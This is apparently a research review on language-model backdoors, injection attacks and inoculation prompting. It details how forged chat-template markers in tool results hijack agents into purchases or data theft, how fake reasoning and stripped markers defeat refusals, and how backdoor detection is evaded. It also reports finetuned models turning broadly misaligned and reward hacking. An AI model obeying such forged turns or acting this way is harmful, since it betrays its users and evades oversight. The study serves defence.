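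$$s(t) = \operatorname{average}\,\lVert \Delta W\, x(t) \rVert, \qquad z(t) = \frac{s(t) - \text{mean}(t)}{\text{standard deviation}(t)}$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the same measurement on pairs of harmless finetunes of the same base model. They are essential because all finetuning tends to affect some tokens more than others. The raw scores had a correlation of 0.78 even between two unrelated harmless finetunes.

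A filter first removed punctuation and short fragments from vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Among the remaining tokens, the one with the highest z was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The filter might also discard the pieces of a random string of letters and digits, although an attacker could change the filter. The models had fewer than half a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on one the size of Qwen3-8B. A trainer who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar penalized the trigger's score during training, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and the backdoors still worked as well as before.

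Khilar also reviews proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. These proofs cover particular types of network and do not apply to backdoors created by finetuning on examples, the method Si and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used to install their strings.

Someone who runs the model may even be able to switch modes without any string. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger changed the output language from English to French or German. The experimenters used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features, and found that some features could cause the language change without the trigger. However, they found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so they had to know the trigger first.

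None of these experiments tried to recover a magic token or a SudoLM key, and the most successful ones used simple triggers or small models. Even so, their results make it unwise to rely on a secret string when releasing weights, because someone searching for it can make unlimited attempts and easily check each one. Some developers have proposed keys that act outside the prompt, which would at least keep them out of the text that a model reads and might repeat.

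### Altered chat templates

Whoever edits a model's chat template can choose the prefix for everyone who uses that copy. Many people download a model with its tokenizer and chat template, often from someone other than the original developer, and run them without inspecting them. If the developer had put a "good" label in the template, an editor could remove it or replace it with the "bad" one.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that an altered template can add instructions to the system prompt without the user noticing. These instructions made models misclassify any text that contained a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time in tests on six open and three closed models. It requires no training and leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing the weights with the developer's originals would not reveal it. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the altered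 files, and a language model that Wang and colleagues used to inspect templates caught only a small fraction of them.

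## Can text from outside imitate a control token?

Someone who can only supply text may still be able to insert a reserved token. If they type the characters that spell a turn marker, the server's settings determine whether the model receives the marker's reserved id or ordinary subwords. Zhan and colleagues tested six chat and tool markers in vLLM, a common program for running models. It passed all six to the model as reserved ids, whether they appeared in a user's message or a tool result.

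### Forged turns

Early work showed how much a chat model's safety training can depend on its markers. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent 520 harmful requests to eight models. With the normal template, Llama 3 gave no harmful answers, as judged by a moderation model. With all the markers removed, it gave harmful answers to 50% of the requests. When they kept the markers but wrote the first few words of the assistant's reply, the figure was 84%. With another company's markers, it gave almost no harmful answers. Its refusals seem to have depended on the input looking like a conversation rather than on the exact tokens.

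Removing markers requires some control over the template, which the API for GPT-3.5 allowed and those for Gemini and Claude did not. Training on examples of the attacks also helped. After 20 passes, the success rate of a fixed opening phrase against Vicuna fell from 89% to 2%, but Vicuna's score on a chat benchmark also fell, from 6.28 to 6.02.

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, studied an attacker who controls only a tool result. They wrapped the attacker's instruction in the target model's own markers, so that it looked like a new turn in the conversation. Across six open-weight models, this raised the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from about 5% to 32%, and on InjecAgent from about 15% to 46%. The effect varied a lot between models. On InjecAgent, the success rate rose from 0% to 57% for GLM-4.5, but from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2, whose template has only a light separator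 between turns.

The attack also worked on some closed models, whose templates are secret. Chang and colleagues raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6% to 40% by using the template of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Telling the model to ignore injected instructions, or repeating the user's request after the tool result, did not stop the attack. Programs that detect injections reduced the attack's success, but they delete the whole tool result when they find something suspicious, so the agent often can't finish its task.

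A server could also delete anything that looks like a marker. To get around this, Chang and colleagues changed a tenth of the template's characters at random, and the attack still worked better than plain text. Many of the altered markers would no longer have matched a reserved token, so their appearance must have had some effect. But changing the characters also changes the token ids, so these experiments can't show how much of the effect comes from the markers' appearance and how much from their ids.

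### The identity gap

To separate the two, Zhan and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the token ids. They used InjecAgent cases in which an agent reads a tool result containing a forged block. The block appears to end the tool result, open a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and then open a new user turn. An attack succeeds if the agent's next output calls the attacker's tool.

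They encoded each prompt in three ways that decode to exactly the same bytes:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers have their reserved ids.
- **Split:** the forged markers are ordinary subwords.
- **Matched:** the forged markers have their reserved ids, but some ordinary words earlier in the tool result are broken into smaller pieces than usual.

The Matched version is a control for length. Splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, depending on the model, and this alone might disrupt the attack. Matched has exactly as many tokens as Split, so the only important difference between them is whether the markers have their reserved ids. Zhan and colleagues call the difference in attack success rate (ASR) the identity gap:

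$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

Under Reserved, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 98.2% of the 400 cases in which the attacker wants the agent to do something harmful, such as making an unwanted purchase. Under Matched, it succeeded in 97.8%, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. Under Split, it succeeded in 39.7%. The same text therefore hijacked the agent in about 391 cases with reserved ids and about 159 without them, an identity gap of about 58 percentage points.

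The table gives the results for all four models. The "plain words" column covers the same instruction with roles written in ordinary English instead of markers. The last column covers a separate set of cases in which the attacker wants to steal data.

| Model | Plain words | Split | Matched | Identity gap | Identity gap, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
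| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 58.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |

On the first three models, the gap is 39 to 66 points, and most of the attack's success comes from the reserved ids. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the attack was less successful with split markers than with plain words.

With Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the attack works nearly as well with split markers, so the gap is 8 points for harmful actions and indistinguishable from zero for data theft. Spelling has a much larger effect on this model, as capitalising one letter in each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 points.

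Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the success rate fell from 75% to 36% under Split but rose slightly under Matched. This widened the gap between the two conditions to 50 points. The model can apparently infer from the spelling that a new turn is supposed to have started, but it often needs to reason to do so, whereas with the reserved ids it acts on the instruction without reasoning.

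The gap also appears on AgentDojo, where the attacker has to achieve a whole goal over several steps. It was 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 8 and 18 for harmful actions on InjecAgent. The attack generally succeeds less often on AgentDojo, which leaves less room for a gap. On its banking tasks, for example, the success rate against Llama-3.1 was 19% under Matched and 7% under Split. The gap is only 12 points, but splitting the markers cut successful attacks by about two-thirds.

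### One learned vector

An id is only an index into the model's table of vectors, so the effect must come from the vector. Zhan and colleagues tested this by leaving every token in place and replacing only the vector at each forged marker. On Llama-3.1, the real vector gave a success rate of 98%, while the average of the vectors for the marker's subwords gave 58%. The vector of the ordinary token closest to the marker's also gave 98%. On Qwen3-8B, neither substitute matched the real vector, but the gap was much smaller.

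Swapping in the vector of an unrelated reserved token kept the attack at or near full strength on both Llama and Qwen. Changing the forged turn from a system turn to a user turn also barely changed the gap on these models, although it reduced the gap on GLM-4.5 by 25 points. Llama and Qwen seem to respond mainly to a signal that a new turn has begun, regardless of the speaker's role.

The likely source of this signal is instruction tuning, the finetuning that teaches a model to follow instructions in a conversation. During this training, the markers appear only where a turn really starts or ends, which makes them reliable labels in the same way as the source labels in conditional training. To test this, Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured how much the reserved ids raised the logit of the attacker's tool relative to that of the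 user's tool:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A difference of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds of the attacker's tool, and one of 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500. None of the base models clearly favoured the reserved ids, and two disfavoured them. Instruction tuning moved all three models in the same direction, but by very different amounts.

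These findings contradict an earlier result in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng et al., 2026). When Deng and colleagues split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack relies on how the markers look.

When Zhan and colleagues measured the same probability on their own Qwen3-8B cases, it also barely moved, yet the same splitting method lowered the attack success rate by 54 points. The earlier study had included only cases where the attack already worked, and in the equivalent cases here, the probability always started above 99%. This version of the test also supplies the start of a tool call, so the probability cannot reflect cases where the model would have called no tool. On Llama-3.1, where the probability had more room to fall, it dropped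 from 96% to 56%. This explanation seems convincing, particularly because it reproduces the original number.

### Limits of the tokenizer defence

Developers can defend against imitated control tokens by encoding markers in outside text as ordinary subwords. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option for this, but it applies only to tokens that the model's configuration file declares special. Many developers do not declare the markers for tool calls and tool results as special, so the tokenizer still encodes them as reserved tokens when the option is on.

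Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, at least one tool marker remains unprotected. A forged block made only of such markers had an identity gap of 9 to 20 points on the four models they tested. Its success rates were 18 to 51 points lower than those of a forged system turn, but it arrives through the channel that carries untrusted text.

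A more thorough fix is to encode outside text separately, with a copy of the tokenizer that cannot produce reserved ids. This requires no training, but the server must track which parts of the prompt came from outside. The fix changed none of the tokens in 545 harmless tool results from AgentDojo and had no clear effect on how often Qwen3-8B completed its real tasks.

Even then, an attacker can look for other ways to write the markers. Zhan and colleagues tried more than 100 alternatives per model, none of which used a reserved id, and tested the most successful one on new cases. Against Llama-3.1, that alternative succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 98% for the original attack with no defense in place and 53% for the best of six simple respellings. On all four models, the best alternative came within 2 to 12 points of the attack with no defense. On three of the models, the best alternative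 replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector is close to the marker's.

The defence therefore stops an attacker who copies the template, but probably not one who searches for other text that imitates the control token. This search is easiest for open-weight models, because anyone can look up their vectors.

### Imitation by style

An attacker may not need markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds. They put identical passages of web text inside each role's markers and trained a probe (a simple classifier) to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

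They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, which included the model's reasoning. The probe identified the reasoning text as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the markers were correct, 83% when there were none, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside the markers for a user's message. The style of the text had the same effect on the model's activations as the markers, and outweighed them when the two disagreed.

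To exploit this, Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning in the model's own style to harmful requests. The attack's success rate rose from at most 4% to between 17% and 52% on three GPT-5 models, and to more than 80% on o4-mini and two gpt-oss models. Absurd arguments, such as that a request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. Putting the same arguments in a different style cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

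Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's activations). That seems too strong, because Zhan and colleagues moved the success rate by up to 66 points by changing only the ids. The two sets of experiments are compatible if models use both markers and style to identify who is speaking, and rely on them to different degrees. We would expect something like this from Edelman and colleagues' argument that training doesn't guarantee a clean rule for reading markers. A defender with perfect control over the reserved tokens would still face attacks through style.

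### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others, so that a successful imitation matters less. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues were the first to do this, in 2024, when they trained GPT-3.5 with three levels of priority. OpenAI now ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with all the higher-ranking ones.

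Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *IH-Challenge*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions. Each task has a simple high-priority rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program can check whether an answer follows it. Another model writes a lower-priority message to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tests it and revises it. GPT-5-Mini gets a reward for answers that follow the rule. Some tasks only look forbidden, so GPT-5-Mini can't succeed by refusing everything.

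Over 16 tests, the average share of answers that followed the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The trained model also did better against fake system messages, an attack that Guo and colleagues had left out of training. On an internal set of prompt injections, its score rose from 44% to 100%, but those attacks were fixed, and attackers who can adapt are a harder test.

Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one. A second check on the model's answers lowered the second figure to 7.1%. An attacking model trained against the improved GPT-5-Mini kept getting better throughout its training. The improved GPT-5-Mini also gave modestly worse answers in ordinary chats, beating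 an older OpenAI model in 66% of them, down from 71%.

Ranking training seems to make a large difference even when nobody is attacking. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models short, conflicting instructions from different sources. The table shows how often an operator's instruction at the start of the system message (or the developer message, for gpt-oss) won against a later one, among replies that followed either:

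| Model family | Operator's instruction wins |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 63% and 76% |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, which probably explains much of the difference, although the model families differ in other ways too. If replies that followed neither instruction count as failures, the smaller gpt-oss model's score drops to 35%.

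Laddha and colleagues also found that the boundaries between messages affect which instruction a model follows. When two instructions conflicted, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time if both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time if they were in separate messages. This may partly explain why forged turns work. A forged marker makes an instruction buried in a tool result look like a separate, later message, and the Qwen models in particular tend to follow later messages.

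Other researchers have changed the architecture so that instructions and data enter the model in different ways.

### Role markers and quality labels

All these experiments are about role markers. None of them tested a "good" or "bad" token from conditional training.

The encoding problem applies to such tokens anyway, because it comes from the tokenizer and not from what the model has learned. Korbak and colleagues' sampler stopped the model from writing "bad", but it would not have stopped a user from typing it. If a server converted the typed characters into the reserved id, the user would have switched the model to "bad" text. In the toxicity model, the user's "bad" token would probably have overridden the "good" one at the start, and nothing would have switched the model back because further "good" tokens were blocked. A developer can prevent this by encoding outside text separately,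 but the standard option may not cover a label they have added to the vocabulary.

It is much less clear whether an inexact imitation of "bad" would work. The label also acts through a learned vector, so an ordinary token with a similar vector might have some of the same effect. An unrelated reserved token could replace a role marker, which suggests that models don't distinguish sharply between markers. But they have to distinguish more sharply between "good" and "bad", because the two have opposite effects and conditional training would fail if the model confused them.

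Spelling out the label in subwords is probably less effective than spelling out a role marker. Published text contains many chat markers, and a model could learn what they mean from that text. A private label with an arbitrary name might appear in the training data only as a single token, which would leave the model little from which to learn the connection between the label's spelling and its effect.

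Training a model to rank instructions by priority may not help much against a forged label. This training teaches the model which of two instructions to follow, but a label such as "bad" is not an instruction. The label changes what kind of text the model predicts will come next, so it could affect even a model that follows every priority rule.

Zhan and colleagues' method could answer most of these questions. It would require a model with "good" and "bad" tokens, prompts containing a forged "bad", and the same comparison between reserved and split encodings.

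## Can ordinary wording set off a behaviour that was tied to a training prompt?

If training has tied a behaviour to ordinary words instead of a special token, a user may set it off by accident. The best evidence for this comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by finetuning models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) recounts.

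The usual test for broad misbehaviour consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scores the answers, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, or 65% if the prompt also contained hints of programming. Conditional misalignment is the more extreme case in which the misbehaviour appears only when the prompt contains such cues from the training data.

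### Diluting and overwriting bad data

A developer might try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing good data with the bad. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers in various proportions. They asked the models the eight questions with no system prompt, and again with one that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

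Without the system prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix with up to 90% insecure code. With the system prompt, they reached 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when 20% of the data was insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% when 90% was. Once the prompt looked like code, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate by only 2.7 percentage points. On some questions, misalignment was higher at intermediate shares than at high ones.

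A note in the question that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised misalignment, though by less than that system prompt did. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on a mix of good chat answers and bad security advice, behaved similarly when asked to explain things to a complete beginner. Either phrase could easily appear in a normal conversation.

The topic of a question can also trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which the fish and seafood dishes contained poisonous ingredients and all the others were safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary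 questions even when only a tenth of the recipes were poisonous.

Another approach is to train on the bad data first and correct the model afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and finetuned them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. GPT-4o then seemed aligned in the standard test, but with the Python prompt it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

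If the earlier figure of 65% is roughly comparable, the good examples removed more than 99% of the effect. But a corrective dataset may work less well when it looks nothing like the situations in which the model misbehaves. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that in a training pipeline at Anthropic, safety training on chat conversations eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model worked as an agent. Triggers that researchers deliberately planted have also survived safety training.

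### The idea of inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting accounts for unwanted behaviour in finetuning data by adding an instruction that asks for that behaviour. The instruction is present only during finetuning. Two groups independently proposed this method in papers with the same main title.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the method with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from this data. When each training example had a system prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish, GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but kept answering English questions in English. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method to train a model on programs that cheat by targeting the test cases, and the model learned to program without learning to cheat.

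Both groups think it works because the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. Training raises the logit z of each token y in the training answer, and the strength of this push depends on how probable the token already is:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p(y)$$

If the model gives the next token of a bad answer a probability of 2%, training on that answer pushes the probability up with a strength of 0.98, which is one minus the probability. If an inoculation prompt has already raised the probability to 80%, the push is only 0.20, so there is much less pressure to change the model's default behaviour.

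Several results fit this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it, although the relationship was noisy. Tan and colleagues compared a prompt that described the insecure code with a very similar one that did not mention errors, and only the first prevented emergent misalignment. They also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was Bob then inoculated it against Spanish. The same method with "Alice", who writes in capitals, had a much weaker effect.

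In Tan and colleagues' experiments, adding the single sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. The datasets included insecure code and examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that inoculated models that had learned to reward hack were about as aligned as models that never learned it.

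Inoculation also has drawbacks. The developer has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened its effect.

### Triggers after inoculation

Tan and colleagues noticed early on that inoculated behaviour was easy to bring back. A model that had learned to write insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt became broadly misaligned again when given the system prompt "You write secure code".

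Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models in the same way and tried a range of system prompts. The models gave misaligned answers when the prompt described them as "maximally truth-seeking" or as direct and honest, and especially often when it encouraged political incorrectness. The original GPT-4.1 and models finetuned on secure code did not react to these prompts in this way. The "malicious, evil" prompt itself also led to misaligned answers, but this is less informative because it explicitly calls for bad behaviour.

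Dubiński and colleagues also tested a dataset that gives a model a hidden persona. It contains 90 answers that match the biography of Adolf Hitler, all in an unusual format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. They then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters in roleplay. In seven of them, the rate fell to 1% or less without a system prompt but was close to 100% with the inoculation prompt.

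An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, as did some apparently unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the original. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but brought the persona back 90% of the time in others. The same sentence also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so this example is weaker evidence against inoculation than it appears.

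The choice of inoculation prompt made a large difference. With a prompt about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, no model called itself Hitler by default, and only close paraphrases of the prompt brought the persona back. Just removing the word "well-known" kept the persona from appearing. But some other prompts still raised the rate of misaligned answers.

### The model's own answers and reasoning

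Most of these experiments trained a model on answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from its own answers (on-policy training). To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues had models answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, then finetuned each model on either its own answers or another model's. The same inoculation prompt was present throughout. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions when that prompt was restored. The DeepSeek and Qwen models had a longer prompt than GPT-4.1.

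| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

On-policy training also stopped GPT-4.1 from reacting to harmless or opposite versions of the prompt. In another experiment, the training requests said the insecure code was for teaching, which acts as a kind of inoculation. Under a similar classroom prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time if another model had written the training code and never if it had written the code itself. The benefit seems real for two of the three models, and there is no clear explanation for why Qwen3-32B benefited so little.

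Including reasoning in the training data also helps. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the inoculation prompt after training on another model's answers and the reasoning behind them. Dubiński and colleagues compare this with 18.4% in their earlier experiment. The rate was 6.3% when they used the new answers without the reasoning, so the reasoning accounts for only the last 3.2 percentage points of the fall. They suggest that a line of reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" works as additional inoculation.

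These findings matter because Anthropic's training involves both on-policy learning and reasoning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning that resembled production training, and Anthropic has begun to use inoculation in training Claude. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts afterwards and finetuned on the result, misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tests. The 75% to 90% figure comes from tests without the inoculation prompt, so it does not measure how much misalignment a trigger could bring back.

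### Similar internal states

The wording alone does not easily explain why a call for honesty would set off a behaviour that a model learned as "malicious". Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, against five kinds of bad advice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt and 48.1% with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Less direct prompts gave rates in between.

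For each system prompt t, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's activations h at the last token before its answer, for a set of questions Q. They compared these with μ, the average activations at the same point in the inoculated training examples:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q, t),\, \mu\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. If a(t) is high, the prompt puts the model in much the same state as the inoculation prompt did in training.

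They then ranked the prompts by a(t) and by how much misbehaviour each one caused. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column uses how similar each prompt is in meaning to the inoculation prompt, as measured by a separate text model. The capitals experiment repeated Tan and colleagues' test with foreign-language answers in capital letters.

| Behaviour and model | Internal similarity | Text similarity |
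|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative figures probably arise because some of the prompts told the model not to use capitals. These prompts are worded similarly to the inoculation prompt but seem to put the model in a different state, so an opposite instruction does not always trigger the behaviour.

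The results are correlational because Kwon and colleagues did not change the internal state directly to see whether the behaviour followed. The measure needs only the activations before the answer, so a developer could use it to quickly screen thousands of system prompts for likely triggers. Anyone with the weights and a good guess at the inoculation prompt could do the same.

If ordinary words make poor triggers because similar wording can also set off the behaviour, a token with no prior meaning might work better. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* by adding a new "quarantine" token to a 120-billion-parameter base model. Since the token had no meaning at first, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of text describing AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well elsewhere. They then finetuned the model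 to give risky advice, with a system prompt saying it was in quarantine mode.

Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and showed broader misalignment 17% of the time, compared with 49% and 41% for a model that had not read the documents. But prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts still increased misalignment when the token was absent. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on broader misalignment. The token method did not work reliably in smaller and larger models of the same family. Although the token was new, the model could also have learned to depend on the surrounding sentences and the risky advice itself, which were not new.

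### Is the misalignment only hidden?

Inoculation may work partly because the model learns to do what it was taught only when the training prompt is present, which is not the explanation its inventors give. Every training example has that prompt, and the tests do not. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, links this to a "conditionalisation confound", in which a change of context between training and testing looks like selective learning. If this occurs, inoculation should weaken the wanted behaviour too, and in their experiments it did. Tan and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect when inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it less consistent in its use of capitals.

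Dubiński and colleagues describe similar evidence from Bejjani's experiments on a small Llama model. The prompts that best prevented misalignment by default were also the strongest triggers for it after training. However, a prompt that strongly asks for bad behaviour might do well on both measures even if the model had not come to depend on it.

The meaning of the prompt evidently matters in at least some settings, so dependence on a fixed prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues' prompt without the mention of errors did not prevent misalignment, although it was just as fixed as the one that worked. When O'Brien and colleagues finetuned a model with the quarantine prompt but without the documents that explained it, misalignment did not fall.

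A better way to tell whether inoculation merely hides misalignment is to compare models trained with and without it while the trigger is present. If inoculation only hid the behaviour, the two should misbehave equally often. Dubiński and colleagues report the necessary numbers for four experiments:

| Model and training data | Trigger | Without inoculation | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | Classroom prompt | 64.1% | 8.0% |
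| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | Inoculation prompt | 17.9% to 24.9% | 0.2% to 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | Inoculation prompt | 5.8% to 17.3% | 2.7% to 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1, Hitler persona | Inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |

The ranges cover five versions of the training data, whose answers vary from likely to unlikely under the model's own probabilities. The last row shows how often the model called itself Hitler, and the other rows show how often it gave misaligned answers.

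In the first two experiments, inoculation greatly reduced misalignment even under the trigger, so it prevented much of the bad behaviour rather than hiding it. Inoculation made little difference for Qwen3-32B when the training answers were unlike the model's own. In the last experiment, it created a powerful trigger where there had been none. The criticism that inoculation hides misalignment is therefore right in some cases and mostly wrong in others, and we cannot yet predict which.

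A developer who has to train on bad data still seems better off with inoculation than without it. In the insecure-code experiment, the models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 57.7% of the time without inoculation and 0.2% of the time with it. The developer also knows the inoculation prompt and can test variations on it, whereas the cues left by an unnoticed batch of bad data could be anything. But a developer who runs only the standard test may mistake a clean result for proof that the problem has gone.

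The triggers differ in who can use them. The Python and fishing cues worked in the user's question, so anyone who can type into a chat could supply them. Researchers mostly used the system prompt, which the host controls, to test the triggers left by inoculation prompts. A company that rents the model could easily write something about honesty or truth-seeking there without knowing it was a trigger.

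### Stratified inoculation

Dymkiewicz and colleagues attribute the leaks to using the inoculation prompt on every training example, which leaves the model with no examples of how to behave without it. Their remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain or might contain the bad behaviour. Examples that are almost certainly safe get other prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant facts and instructions that contradict the inoculation prompt.

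This takes little safe data. In the main experiments, 250 distinct examples, repeated to fill 1,250 of the 5,000 training positions, were enough. The experiments covered five pairs of wanted and unwanted behaviours, such as writing French and writing in capitals, and tested each pair on a single model. On average, the unwanted behaviour under prompts that did not ask for it fell to about the level of models trained only on safe data. The wanted behaviour was also stronger than with ordinary inoculation. Emergent misalignment was lower in both settings where it was measured, though only modestly in one.

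When Dymkiewicz and colleagues wrongly sorted bad examples in with the safe ones, the bad behaviour quickly came back. Sorting safe examples in with the bad ones did little harm, and it weakened the inoculation prompt as a trigger because the model then saw some good answers after that prompt.

Without further restriction, the inoculation prompt still works as a trigger, by design. To restrict it, researchers added a password to the bad examples and trained the model to answer safely when the password was wrong or missing. Single-token passwords separated the two behaviours more cleanly than random strings of several tokens, which counts against using strings like Si and colleagues' magic tokens. An unused reserved token worked about as well as a rare word, and a server could block users from entering it, though someone who runs the model could still do so. In some settings, the right password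 brought back part of the bad behaviour even without the inoculation prompt.

### Consistency training

Another repair is to train the model to ignore the trigger. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, took inoculated models and collected 200 of each model's answers y to questions x with no system prompt. They then put the inoculation prompt p in front of the same questions and trained the model to give the same answers, by minimising

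$$-\sum_{(x,\, y)} \log \pi(y \mid p, x)$$

The tests used Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. After training on dangerous advice about extreme sports, the inoculated models almost never gave misaligned answers by default, but did so 28.9% to 40.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt. One pass of consistency training cut that rate by 96% to 100%. Training on the same number of ordinary instruction examples reduced the rate only partly, so the improvement did not come just from more training.

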